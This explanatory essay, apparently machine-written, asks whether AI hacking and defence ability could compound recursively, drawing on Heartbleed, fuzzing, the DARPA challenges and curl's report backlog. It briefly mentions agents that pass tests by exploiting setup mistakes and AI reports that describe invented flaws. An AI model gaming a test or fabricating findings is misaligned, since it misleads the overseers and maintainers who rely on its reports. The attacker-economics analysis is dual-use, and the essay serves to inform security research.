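# Recursive improvement in AI cybersecurity: how gains in attack and defence could compound

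## Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and security agents

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping people out of computer systems and data they have no right to use. Much of that work concerns mistakes in software. Large programs run to millions of lines of code, some of which contain errors, and a few of those errors let a stranger read, change or take over something private. Finding such errors used to require scarce specialists. AI systems now do a growing share of this work for both attackers and defenders, and each generation of systems soon follows the last. This raises the possibility of recursive improvement, in which each gain in a system's ability helps produce the next. Whether this could happen within cybersecurity alone, and whether defence would keep pace with attack if it did, depends a good deal on how flaws arise, who looks for them and how long repairs take.

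A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. An attacker who knows of a vulnerability still needs an exploit, and building one can be harder than finding the flaw. A *patch* is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects a system only once it is installed. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that those responsible for the software do not know about or have not yet fixed.

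### The life of one flaw

The Heartbleed flaw, which OpenSSL's developers fixed in 2014, went through every stage in public view. OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that many web servers use to protect their traffic. On 31 December 2011 one of its developers added a feature that lacked a safety check, and the colleague who reviewed the change did not notice. The missing check let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The project released the faulty version in March 2012, and the flaw stayed in the public code for two years.

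*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) reconstructs how the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL was found and disclosed. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release a patch, which came out with a public warning on 7 April. A few companies, including Facebook, had heard privately beforehand, but others with as much at stake, such as Cisco, learned of it when the public did.

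The announcement of Heartbleed also alerted attackers. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no attempts to exploit the vulnerability before the announcement and attempts from almost 700 sources after it, the first within 24 hours. eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* recounts that the Canada Revenue Agency shut down its online tax filing on 8 April 2014 after a breach. Eight days later, police announced the arrest of a 19-year-old student.

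Installing the patch took much longer than writing it. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at the start. All but five of the top 100 sites had patched within a day. Two days after the announcement, 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Progress stalled after about two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement 3% remained vulnerable. The researchers then contacted the operators of the remaining servers in two waves so that they could compare the groups. Patching rose by 47% among those they had reached, so some of the delay occurred because nobody had told the right person.

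The *window of exposure* is the time during which an exploit exists and a given system is still unpatched. The Heartbleed window lasted hours for the largest sites and months for the slowest to patch. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch after a flaw becomes known. Heartbleed suggests that this assumption was already unreliable in 2014, although that flaw was unusually easy to exploit.

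A patch also can't undo earlier leaks. Sites that had been vulnerable to Heartbleed needed new certificates, the digital credentials that prove a site's identity. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old secret key, so they gained no protection.

### Who does the work

Software makers write the patches, and these makers are not always large companies. The OpenSSL project, for example, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when the Heartbleed flaw became public. Independent researchers and security firms look for flaws in other people's software to build a reputation, win consulting work, or earn the rewards ("bug bounties") that many makers pay.

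Criminals mostly want money, and the main limit on their attacks has been skilled labour. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers therefore had to choose between spending months on one valuable target, as the intruders at the credit-reporting company Equifax did, and running the same crude automated attack against thousands. They worry that AI makes tailored attacks cheap enough to aim at everyone.

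An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can report it, which protects its own citizens, or keep it secret and use it to spy. After a press report that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed and kept quiet, Daniel (2014), the White House cybersecurity coordinator, denied it in *Heartbleed*. He also listed the questions he asked whenever an agency wanted to withhold a flaw, including how widely the vulnerable system was used, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and how likely someone else was to find it. Codenomicon found Heartbleed twelve days after Google did.

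Defenders inside organisations install patches and watch for intruders. They also break into their own systems to learn what an attacker would find, a practice known as penetration testing or red teaming. So a tool that gets better at finding and exploiting flaws can help either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it and what they do afterwards.

### What a security agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A *security agent* combines an AI model with tools, instructions and memory, together called the *scaffold*, to carry out security tasks over many steps. For example, the model reads some code and proposes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model proposes another. This continues until the task is done or the budget runs out. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into the code that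 coordinates the agent's work and the written guidance that the model reads, and notes that developers can improve an agent by changing either of these or by training the model itself.

One way to train the model is to have it imitate worked solutions from human experts or a stronger model. Ullah and colleagues note that a model trained this way does not surpass its teacher. *Reinforcement learning* avoids this limit. The model attempts a task many times, and a *verifier* automatically checks which attempts succeeded. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. For instance, the model can learn to repair faulty programs without being shown how. The verifier might check that the fault is gone and that the program still does its job.

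The method requires a *resettable environment*, a test setting that can be returned to its starting state before each practice attempt, because an attempt at a security task may crash a program or wreck a server. Ullah and colleagues describe these environments as expensive to build and limited in variety, which is one reason developers often work on the scaffold instead.

### How people measure ability

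The oldest kind of test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. Organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and competitors show that they broke in by producing it. Hackers have competed this way since 1996, when the hacker convention DEF CON held the first widely recognised contest. In some contests, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's. Researchers now test AI on collections of these puzzles, such as Cybench. Scoring is unambiguous, but the puzzles are small and their designers made each one to have a solution.

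Benchmarks built from past flaws are closer to real work, because the agent has to search a large codebase that was not written as a test. In CyberGym, one of the best known, the agent gets the code of a real software project and must produce an input that triggers a flaw the developers have since fixed. In other benchmarks, it must write the patch or a full exploit. The weakness of these benchmarks is that the flaw, the fix and often a discussion of both are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them.

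A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network used to test whether an agent can carry out a long series of steps. An attacking agent might start on one machine and have to move through several others to reach a target. When Zhuo and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks in early 2026, they found that the benchmarks left out critical steps of a real attack, such as combining several exploits. Ranges help to fill that gap, though a simulated network with nobody defending it is easier to break into than a guarded one. Scores on all these tests have changed so quickly that even year-old figures are misleading.

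### From random noise to the AI Cyber Challenge

Automated flaw-finding is much older than language models. One night in 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was connected to his office computer by telephone during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added garbage characters to what he typed, and programs kept crashing on them. He set the problem as a class project. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a chapter of a textbook he co-wrote, tells the story. The one student team that succeeded fed random input to standard Unix programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, by Miller, Fredriksen and So, reported that on each version of Unix they tried, between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed.

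This technique, called *fuzzing*, is appealing because it only checks whether the program crashes or hangs. Nobody has to specify the correct output, but a program that produces wrong output without crashing or hanging passes the test. Modern fuzzers use inputs that are less random than Miller's line noise. They start from sample inputs, alter them, record which parts of the program each new input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new parts.

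A year after Heartbleed became public, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, rediscovered it with a fairly simple fuzzing setup and no prior knowledge of its specifics. By then the Linux Foundation had responded to Heartbleed by creating a fund for critical free software. Google worked with that fund to develop OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes such software continuously. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes an early case in a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. The service found a new flaw a few hours after the change that caused it, the maintainer fixed it, and the service confirmed the fix, all within a day. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

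Fuzzing reaches only the code that a small connecting program exposes to it. For years people wrote these programs by hand, but in 2023 Google began using language models to write more of them. The Hacker News (2024) reported that this led to the discovery of a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google judged that the existing human-written tests could not have found it.

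Meanwhile DARPA, the US military's research agency, had been trying to automate the whole job, including repairs. Its Cyber Grand Challenge drew over 100 teams, and seven machines competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, they spent nearly twelve hours searching unfamiliar software for flaws, patching their own copies and attacking one another's, with no human help. The winner was Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, and DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to play in DEF CON's contest for humans. The demonstration was limited in that the machines worked on programs written for the contest, running on a special operating system, and had no language models to help.

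The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested systems on real open-source software and gave teams access to commercial language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the final in detail. Seven of the 42 original entrants took part, and their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on historical flaws, so that no system could have seen the answers in training. A patch earned up to six points and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, with late entries worth half as much as immediate ones. Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with language models that searched for flaws directly, while the other two relied mainly on fuzzing and used the models in a supporting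 role.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). One sentence on that page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, as do Ullah and colleagues, among others, but 43 is 80% of the 54 found. An editor's note on the page gives 68% as a share of the planted flaws. The semifinal percentages in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* are also shares of all planted flaws.

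| | Planted | Found | Patched | Patched, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, 2025 | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |

In the semifinal, the systems patched 68% of the flaws they found, which matches the earlier 68% only by coincidence. That share rose only moderately in a year, and most of the increase in the number of patches came from finding more flaws. The rules and budgets also changed between the rounds, so the comparison is rough.

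These figures also combine the results of all seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any of them found it, so any single system may have found fewer. The organisers supplied the connecting programs through which the systems could reach the code, and writing those is a good part of the work when starting from nothing. However, the systems found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, whereas a bug bounty can range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. Four of the teams released their systems as open source on the day of the results, and the other three were to follow within weeks.

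## What counts as recursive improvement in one domain

Progress counts as recursive only if an earlier gain in ability helped to cause a later one, an idea much older than security agents. The jump in flaws found between the two rounds of the AI Cyber Challenge may not qualify. People built both generations of systems, and better language models, larger budgets and the builders' own work could account for the whole jump.

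### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

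The word "unquestionably" is the weak point, because a better designer does not guarantee a steady supply of better designs. The problems may get harder faster than the designer improves. If a machine is twice as good at research as its predecessor but its problems are three times as hard, progress slows down. The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing assumption explicit in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, frames the question as one of returns on investment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by applying the ability it has to improvement.

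Writers since Good have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and say that this has not happened yet. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

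The broader usage is more helpful for a single domain such as cybersecurity. It allows the system that improves to include the people who train and run the model. Each gain in ability at security tasks must help cause the next, but successive gains can get larger or smaller.

### Four processes that are easy to confuse

A company that runs a security agent on a hundred programs instead of one will find more software flaws. Running the agent repeatedly on the same program also helps, because the attempts differ. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates rose with the number of attempts, although each extra attempt added less. In both cases, the company gets more from the agent by using it more, while the agent's ability stays the same.

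If the company trains the agent on the agent's successful attempts, and the trained version then solves tasks that the old one could not, the agent has completed one round of self-improvement. The gain carries over to programs it has not seen. But one round is weak evidence that another will help, since the training may have fixed a few recurring mistakes and left nothing else to fix.

Recursive improvement needs repeated rounds in which the improved agent contributes something its predecessor could not, and that contribution produces a further gain. If a company trained an agent three times on material from the original version, the agent might get better each time without any gain helping to cause the next, so the number of rounds alone does not show recursion. A fair test would repeat the later rounds with the original agent doing the improving. If the later gains were just as large, the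 earlier ones contributed nothing to them.

A race between attackers and defenders is different again. Attackers build a better tool, defenders respond, and the attackers have to improve to get back in. Each side improves because its rival does, and this can go on for decades with human engineers doing all the work.

A race can still become part of a loop if one side's advances are useful to the other, for example when criminals adopt a testing tool written for defenders. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research in which several developers can together sustain growing improvements even though none could alone. As an invented example, suppose each point a developer gains produces 0.5 points for itself in the next round and 0.6 points for its rival. A developer that gains 10 points on its own will gain 5 in the next round, then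 2.5, and so on towards zero. If both developers gain 10 points, each gains 11 in the next round. The model describes laboratories that learn from one another, so the result applies only loosely to security, where one side's gain can also cancel the other's, as when a patch makes an exploit useless.

### The arithmetic of compounding

A feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. That depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Let *r* be the ratio between them. If the first gain is *g*, the second is *gr*, the third is *gr*², and the total after *n* rounds is

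*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

When *r* is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and the total levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1, the gains stay the same size and the total rises in a straight line. When *r* is above 1, the gains grow and progress accelerates. The table shows the results for an invented first gain of 10 points.

| *r* | Gain in round 5 | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
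|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 41 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 20.7 | 74 | 260 | no limit |

A loop with *r* below 1 can still matter a lot. At 0.9, the gains eventually add up to ten times the first one, which might be enough to surpass every human expert. An *r* of 0.9 is also hard to distinguish from an *r* of 1 early on. If the first gain is 10, the totals after five rounds are 41 and 50, a difference that a noisy benchmark could easily hide.

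Nobody has measured *r* for security. The closest work deals with AI research as a whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on how much engineers say AI speeds them up. They say this figure has been increasing and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

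Burtsev breaks a similar ratio into three parts:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. With invented values of 3 for *a*, one half for *χ* and 1 for *σ*, *R* is 1.5 and small gains grow. If *σ* doubles, *R* falls to 0.75 and small gains fade, even though the AI is no less capable. Burtsev notes that existing evidence is not enough to estimate these quantities separately, even for AI research in general.

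The value of *r* also depends on the choice of measure. If an agent's success rate goes from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the second gain is half the first, so *r* is 0.5. Measured by the average number of tasks per failure, the same agent goes from 10 to 20 and then to 40. The gains are now 10 and 20, so *r* is 2. Ord raises the same problem with chess ratings, where steady progress on the usual Elo scale is exponential progress in the odds of winning. A claim that security ability is "accelerating" therefore means little without a stated measure.

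*r* also doesn't measure how long each round takes. At an *r* of 1.2, five rounds yield 74 points whether each round takes a week or a year, but weekly rounds leave people much less time to respond. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and gives examples ranging from seconds, for redesigning a scaffold, to decades, for developing a new way of making chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model affects only a small part of what makes the agent good.

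Growing gains do not prove that a feedback loop exists. A laboratory that doubles its spending every year may see larger gains every year without any feedback. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is not sufficient evidence of self-amplification, nor is it necessary, since a new loop may at first be too weak to notice.

### Three borderline cases

A modern fuzzer builds on the inputs that reached new code, so each discovery helps produce the next. But it only accumulates inputs for one program, and it starts on an unrelated program with the same abilities as before. This makes it a search that builds on its own results rather than a case of recursive improvement. An agent that kept notes from one program and used them to find flaws in others would be closer to the definition, because its ability would have changed.

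DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, counts as recursive improvement. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. A stronger version played better games, and training on those games made the next version stronger, until AlphaZero was far better than any human. Its progress then flattened out. It never learned to design game-playing programs, and its human-written training method stayed the same throughout. AlphaZero is the best precedent for recursive improvement in a narrow domain, and it shows that such a loop can produce superhuman ability without leading to runaway improvement. However, chess is better suited to this kind of loop than cybersecurity is, because the rules never change, another game takes little time or effort to play, and the result is always clear.

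The third case is a laboratory that uses its current model to build security tests for the successor. This meets the definition if the successor trains on the tests and a model with more security skill builds tests the successor learns more from. Tests that only measure the successor do not improve it, although the distinction can be unclear in practice because developers use test results to decide what to train next. It may also be unclear which skill produced an improvement. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, reviews proposed changes to the company's own code for bugs and security flaws before they take effect. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Better code presumably helps the company build better models, but most of that benefit probably comes from general programming skill.

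### Superhuman ability as a narrow superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version limited to cybersecurity. This would be a system that "surpasses the best humans across virtually all cyber disciplines", in every industry and under realistic conditions, such as incomplete information and opponents who adapt.

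Their case for a separate category rests on how varied the field is. Taking apart an unfamiliar program, breaking encryption and investigating a past intrusion need different tools and different kinds of reasoning, and these differ again between an office network and a factory robot. No human masters all of it, so a system that did would have an advantage no specialist could match, even if it were ordinary at everything else. That seems right as far as it goes, because the damage from a successful attack doesn't depend on the attacker's abilities in other fields.

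The evidence that such a system is near is weaker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a sequence of three tools. The first, in 2023, advised a human who typed the commands, the second ran commands itself, and the third added game-theory calculations of what an opponent was likely to do. On 54 capture-the-flag puzzles, the second tool was 11 times as fast as human experts overall, but it was slower than them at cryptography, at exploiting faulty programs, and on puzzles rated "hard" or "insane". Puzzles rated "very easy" account for two-thirds of the human time in the comparison, and without them the tool is only about 4 times as fast. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the tools. The results are for 2025 systems, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, and they do not establish superhuman ability across the field even for that time.

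More importantly, the proposal describes a level of ability, with little about a loop. Human engineers designed each of the three tools, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that sustained progress still needs human-curated knowledge and data. Security agents could become superhuman just because general-purpose models keep getting better, and a loop could operate among agents still worse than human experts.

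### Doubts about loops in general

Feedback loops in technology are common, but most have not led to explosive progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips running better chip-design software. Such loops usually don't explode because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort.

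Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software may be an exception. They find that the software's efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. If AI systems did all the research, doubling efficiency would let the same computers run about twice as many AI researchers, which could be enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research. They acknowledge that computing power for experiments is limited and that training a new model takes months, but think researchers could find ways around both obstacles. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence for such increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models poorly specified.

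Bottlenecks are the other main objection. If AI can speed up only half of a ten-hour job, the job will still take at least five hours, however fast the AI is. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the parts of the work that AI can help with and then stalls on the rest.

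In Cunningham and colleagues' model of narrow progress, only abilities that help improve AI algorithms feed back into further progress, and other abilities rise as by-products. Hacking skill could be one of these by-products. Each new AI model would be better at hacking because it is better at programming, but its hacking skill would contribute almost nothing to the next model. Security ability would then rise quickly without a feedback loop of its own.

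### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about recursive improvement in cybersecurity can be set out as follows.

1. Success in security tasks can be checked cheaply.
2. Systems do improve by practising on such tasks.
3. The gains compound, so that each one helps to produce the next.
4. Defensive gains do not cancel offensive ones in time.
5. Institutions respond more slowly than capability grows.

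Hence an advance confined to security could outrun the response to it, even if AI in other fields moved slowly.

Wei and colleagues make a conceptual case for the first two premises. An attacker who gets in usually knows it, which gives a clear signal to learn from, and profits from crime can pay for a great deal of computing. They also point out that many live targets can't be reset after a failed attempt, which limits practice. Neither premise establishes the third, because an agent could have a perfect verifier and improve with practice even if each gain were half the size of the last.

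The fourth premise is about the balance between attackers and defenders. If defenders improve and deploy their improvements as fast as attackers do, rising ability on both sides may leave the world no less safe. According to the October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence appear. The outcome therefore depends partly on what defenders build. The fifth premise compares the speed of AI with the speed of institutions, so either faster institutions or slower AI would weaken it.

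The argument's five premises are not independent, and its conclusion does not need all of them. If it did need all five, and each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the argument would hold only about a third of the time. If the third premise is false, attackers could still outpace the response through steady gains or general progress in AI. There would then be no separate loop within security to detect or interrupt, so monitoring would have to cover the AI industry as a whole. If the fourth is false, compounding might even be good news, because defenders could benefit most from it.

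## Why hacking tasks can often be checked automatically

The first premise is that success in a security task is easy to check, which Wei and colleagues base on what success looks like. Someone who decrypts a message can read it, and someone who forges a digital signature can run the ordinary signature check and see it pass. An attack on a database has succeeded if it returns private records. None of these checks requires a person to grade the attempt.

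An automatic check is most useful to someone who can pay for many attempts, and some criminals may have the money. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware, which locks up victims' data until they pay, brings criminals more than a billion dollars a year.

The argument also depends on whether each attempt can start afresh. An attacker who copies a program to their own computer can restart it after every crash. But a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the address that sent a suspicious request. Wei and colleagues call such environments *stateful*, because earlier attempts affect later ones, and assume that an attacker gets only one try in them. An attacker who can reset the environment gets as many tries as the budget allows, which can make up for a low success rate.

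### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
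|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These gains depend on the verifier. With a 5% success rate per attempt, two or three of the 50 attempts will succeed on average, but the agent can't identify them without a check. If it picks one at random, its chance of being right is 5%, the same as if it had tried only once.

Automatic checking can also make each success cheaper. At a 5% success rate, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. In an invented example where each attempt costs $2, a success costs about $40 if the automatic check is free and about $2,040 if an expert charges $100 to inspect each attempt.

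The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts don't influence one another and that the check is never wrong. Even then, each attempt adds less than the one before. If each has a 5% chance of success, the first adds five percentage points to the overall chance and the fiftieth adds 0.4.

Returns from extra attempts usually diminish faster in practice, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent might average 5% because it succeeds 10% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Fifty attempts at each task would then solve just under half of them, compared with 92% if every independent attempt had a 5% chance of success. Agents also tend to repeat the same mistakes across attempts. Wei and colleagues saw agents get stuck within a single run, issuing the same command repeatedly.

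The share of tasks an agent solves within *k* attempts often follows a curve of the form exp(−*a*/*k*ᵇ), where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. The failure rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*k*ᵇ, so if *b* is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many attempts. If each attempt at every task instead had an independent 5% chance of success, about 14 more attempts would halve the failure rate, however many the agent had already made.

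An agent also learns little about its failures from a yes-or-no verdict. Ullah and colleagues object that the rewards in security tasks are often sparse, delayed or impossible to compute. If an agent takes a hundred steps and fails, the verdict doesn't show which step was wrong, and if it never succeeds, training has no success to reinforce. Practice therefore works best on tasks the agent can already do some of the time. Wei and colleagues improved their agent by more than 40% for under $36 of computing, but it could already solve 58% of its test puzzles in a single attempt beforehand.

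### Live networks

On a live network, a failed attempt may alert someone. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure there is a probability *q* that defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in is then

*p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 20% (again, invented figures), this is about 21%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. Without the defenders, it would approach 100% as the attempts added up.

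Attackers can avoid some of this risk by rehearsing. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target, builds a copy of it and improves the agent on that copy before making any live attempt. But the copy doesn't include the people watching the real network or any settings the attacker hasn't discovered.

The limit is also weaker for criminals who don't care which organisation they break into. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker with thousands of possible victims can profit from a low success rate. One attempt on each of 1,000 organisations, at a 5% chance of success, yields 50 break-ins on average without a second try at any of them. These attempts are not fully independent, since organisations often run the same software and one patch can protect many of them. Still, remembering past attempts helps a network's defenders more against an intruder who wants that particular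 network than against one who will accept any.

Defenders can also interfere with the attacker's check. Some defenders put decoy machines on their networks to detect and delay intruders. An agent that breaks into a decoy sees what looks like success, but it has gained nothing of value and may have revealed itself.

### A crash is not an exploit

The simplest way to check whether an agent has found a flaw is to see whether the program crashes, but a crash alone doesn't prove that the agent found the intended flaw. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on AI models the company trained partly on security tasks, says that complex C and C++ programs contain dozens of crashes an agent could trigger. An agent that is supposed to trigger one flaw can therefore easily trigger another.

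The Xiaomi developers also criticise the check in CyberGym, a benchmark built from past flaws. CyberGym runs the agent's input on the program before and after the flaw was patched, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes. If the patch was incomplete, both versions crash and the check rejects a correct answer. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem, because it gave different verdicts on the same input in different runs. Xiaomi later built a stricter automatic check, so good verifiers seem difficult rather than impossible to make.

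The tests can also be faulty. Zhuo and colleagues warn that agents may pass a puzzle by exploiting a mistake in its setup rather than solving it, and that many collections of known flaws have unreliable labels.

A real flaw may still be very hard to exploit. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning tool to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which the maintainers fixed in 2026. In principle, a malicious server could have used it to run code on a user's machine. But an attack needed so many conditions to hold at once that the maintainers thought a crash was the most likely result.

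### False alarms and the people who read them

When real flaws are rare, even a check with a small error rate can pass mostly false reports. If 10 of 10,000 candidate reports describe real flaws, a check that wrongly passes 1% of the others lets through about 100 false reports. Even if it also passes all 10 real ones, someone has to read about 110 reports to find them, and about 91% of those are false. If the check wrongly passed only 0.1%, it would let through about 10 false reports, and about half of the reports that passed would be real.

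An attacker can try each candidate exploit on a private copy of the program and discard the ones that fail. But a maintainer has to understand each vulnerability report, because dismissing a real one leaves users exposed.

Reviewing vulnerability reports can cost far more than generating them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, excluding fixes. Contrast Security sells security tools and the 30 minutes is an assumption, but even at five minutes per finding, the review would cost many times more than the scan.

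One remedy is to filter findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

### How maintainers have coped

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has documented how AI-written reports affect the project. In September 2025 curl's seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and most did not describe a security problem. He told LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, that as of mid-2025 about 5% of submissions had been genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the AI-written reports were invented. One example in Stenberg's slides described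 a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened.

On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. But Stenberg also told the FOSDEM software conference that AI tools could sometimes find flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026). In March, maintainers of other projects told Axios that autonomous agents were flooding them with reports that lacked specific details (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

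Over the spring, reports to curl rose to twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and their quality improved greatly, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%. If these figures are right, curl was receiving reports of roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities a week as in mid-2025. The maintainers could no longer reject most reports as nonsense, and Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to assess.

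Stenberg recorded in *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) that about ten reports a day were arriving by late October. The team decided to handle all but the serious ones in public, so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he writes that over 90% of submissions in recent years were rated below "high" severity. He concedes that the new policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, because they can read about them before the fix is released.

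In November curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in the code in 41 of the 45 cases, but only five were confirmed as vulnerabilities. The reports included ways to reproduce the problems, which can show that a program misbehaves but not whether the misbehaviour matters. That depends on how people use the program, and many of these findings involved situations that no user had ever encountered. The 11% confirmation rate also reflects the stricter standard that curl's maintainers recently adopted for what counts as a vulnerability.

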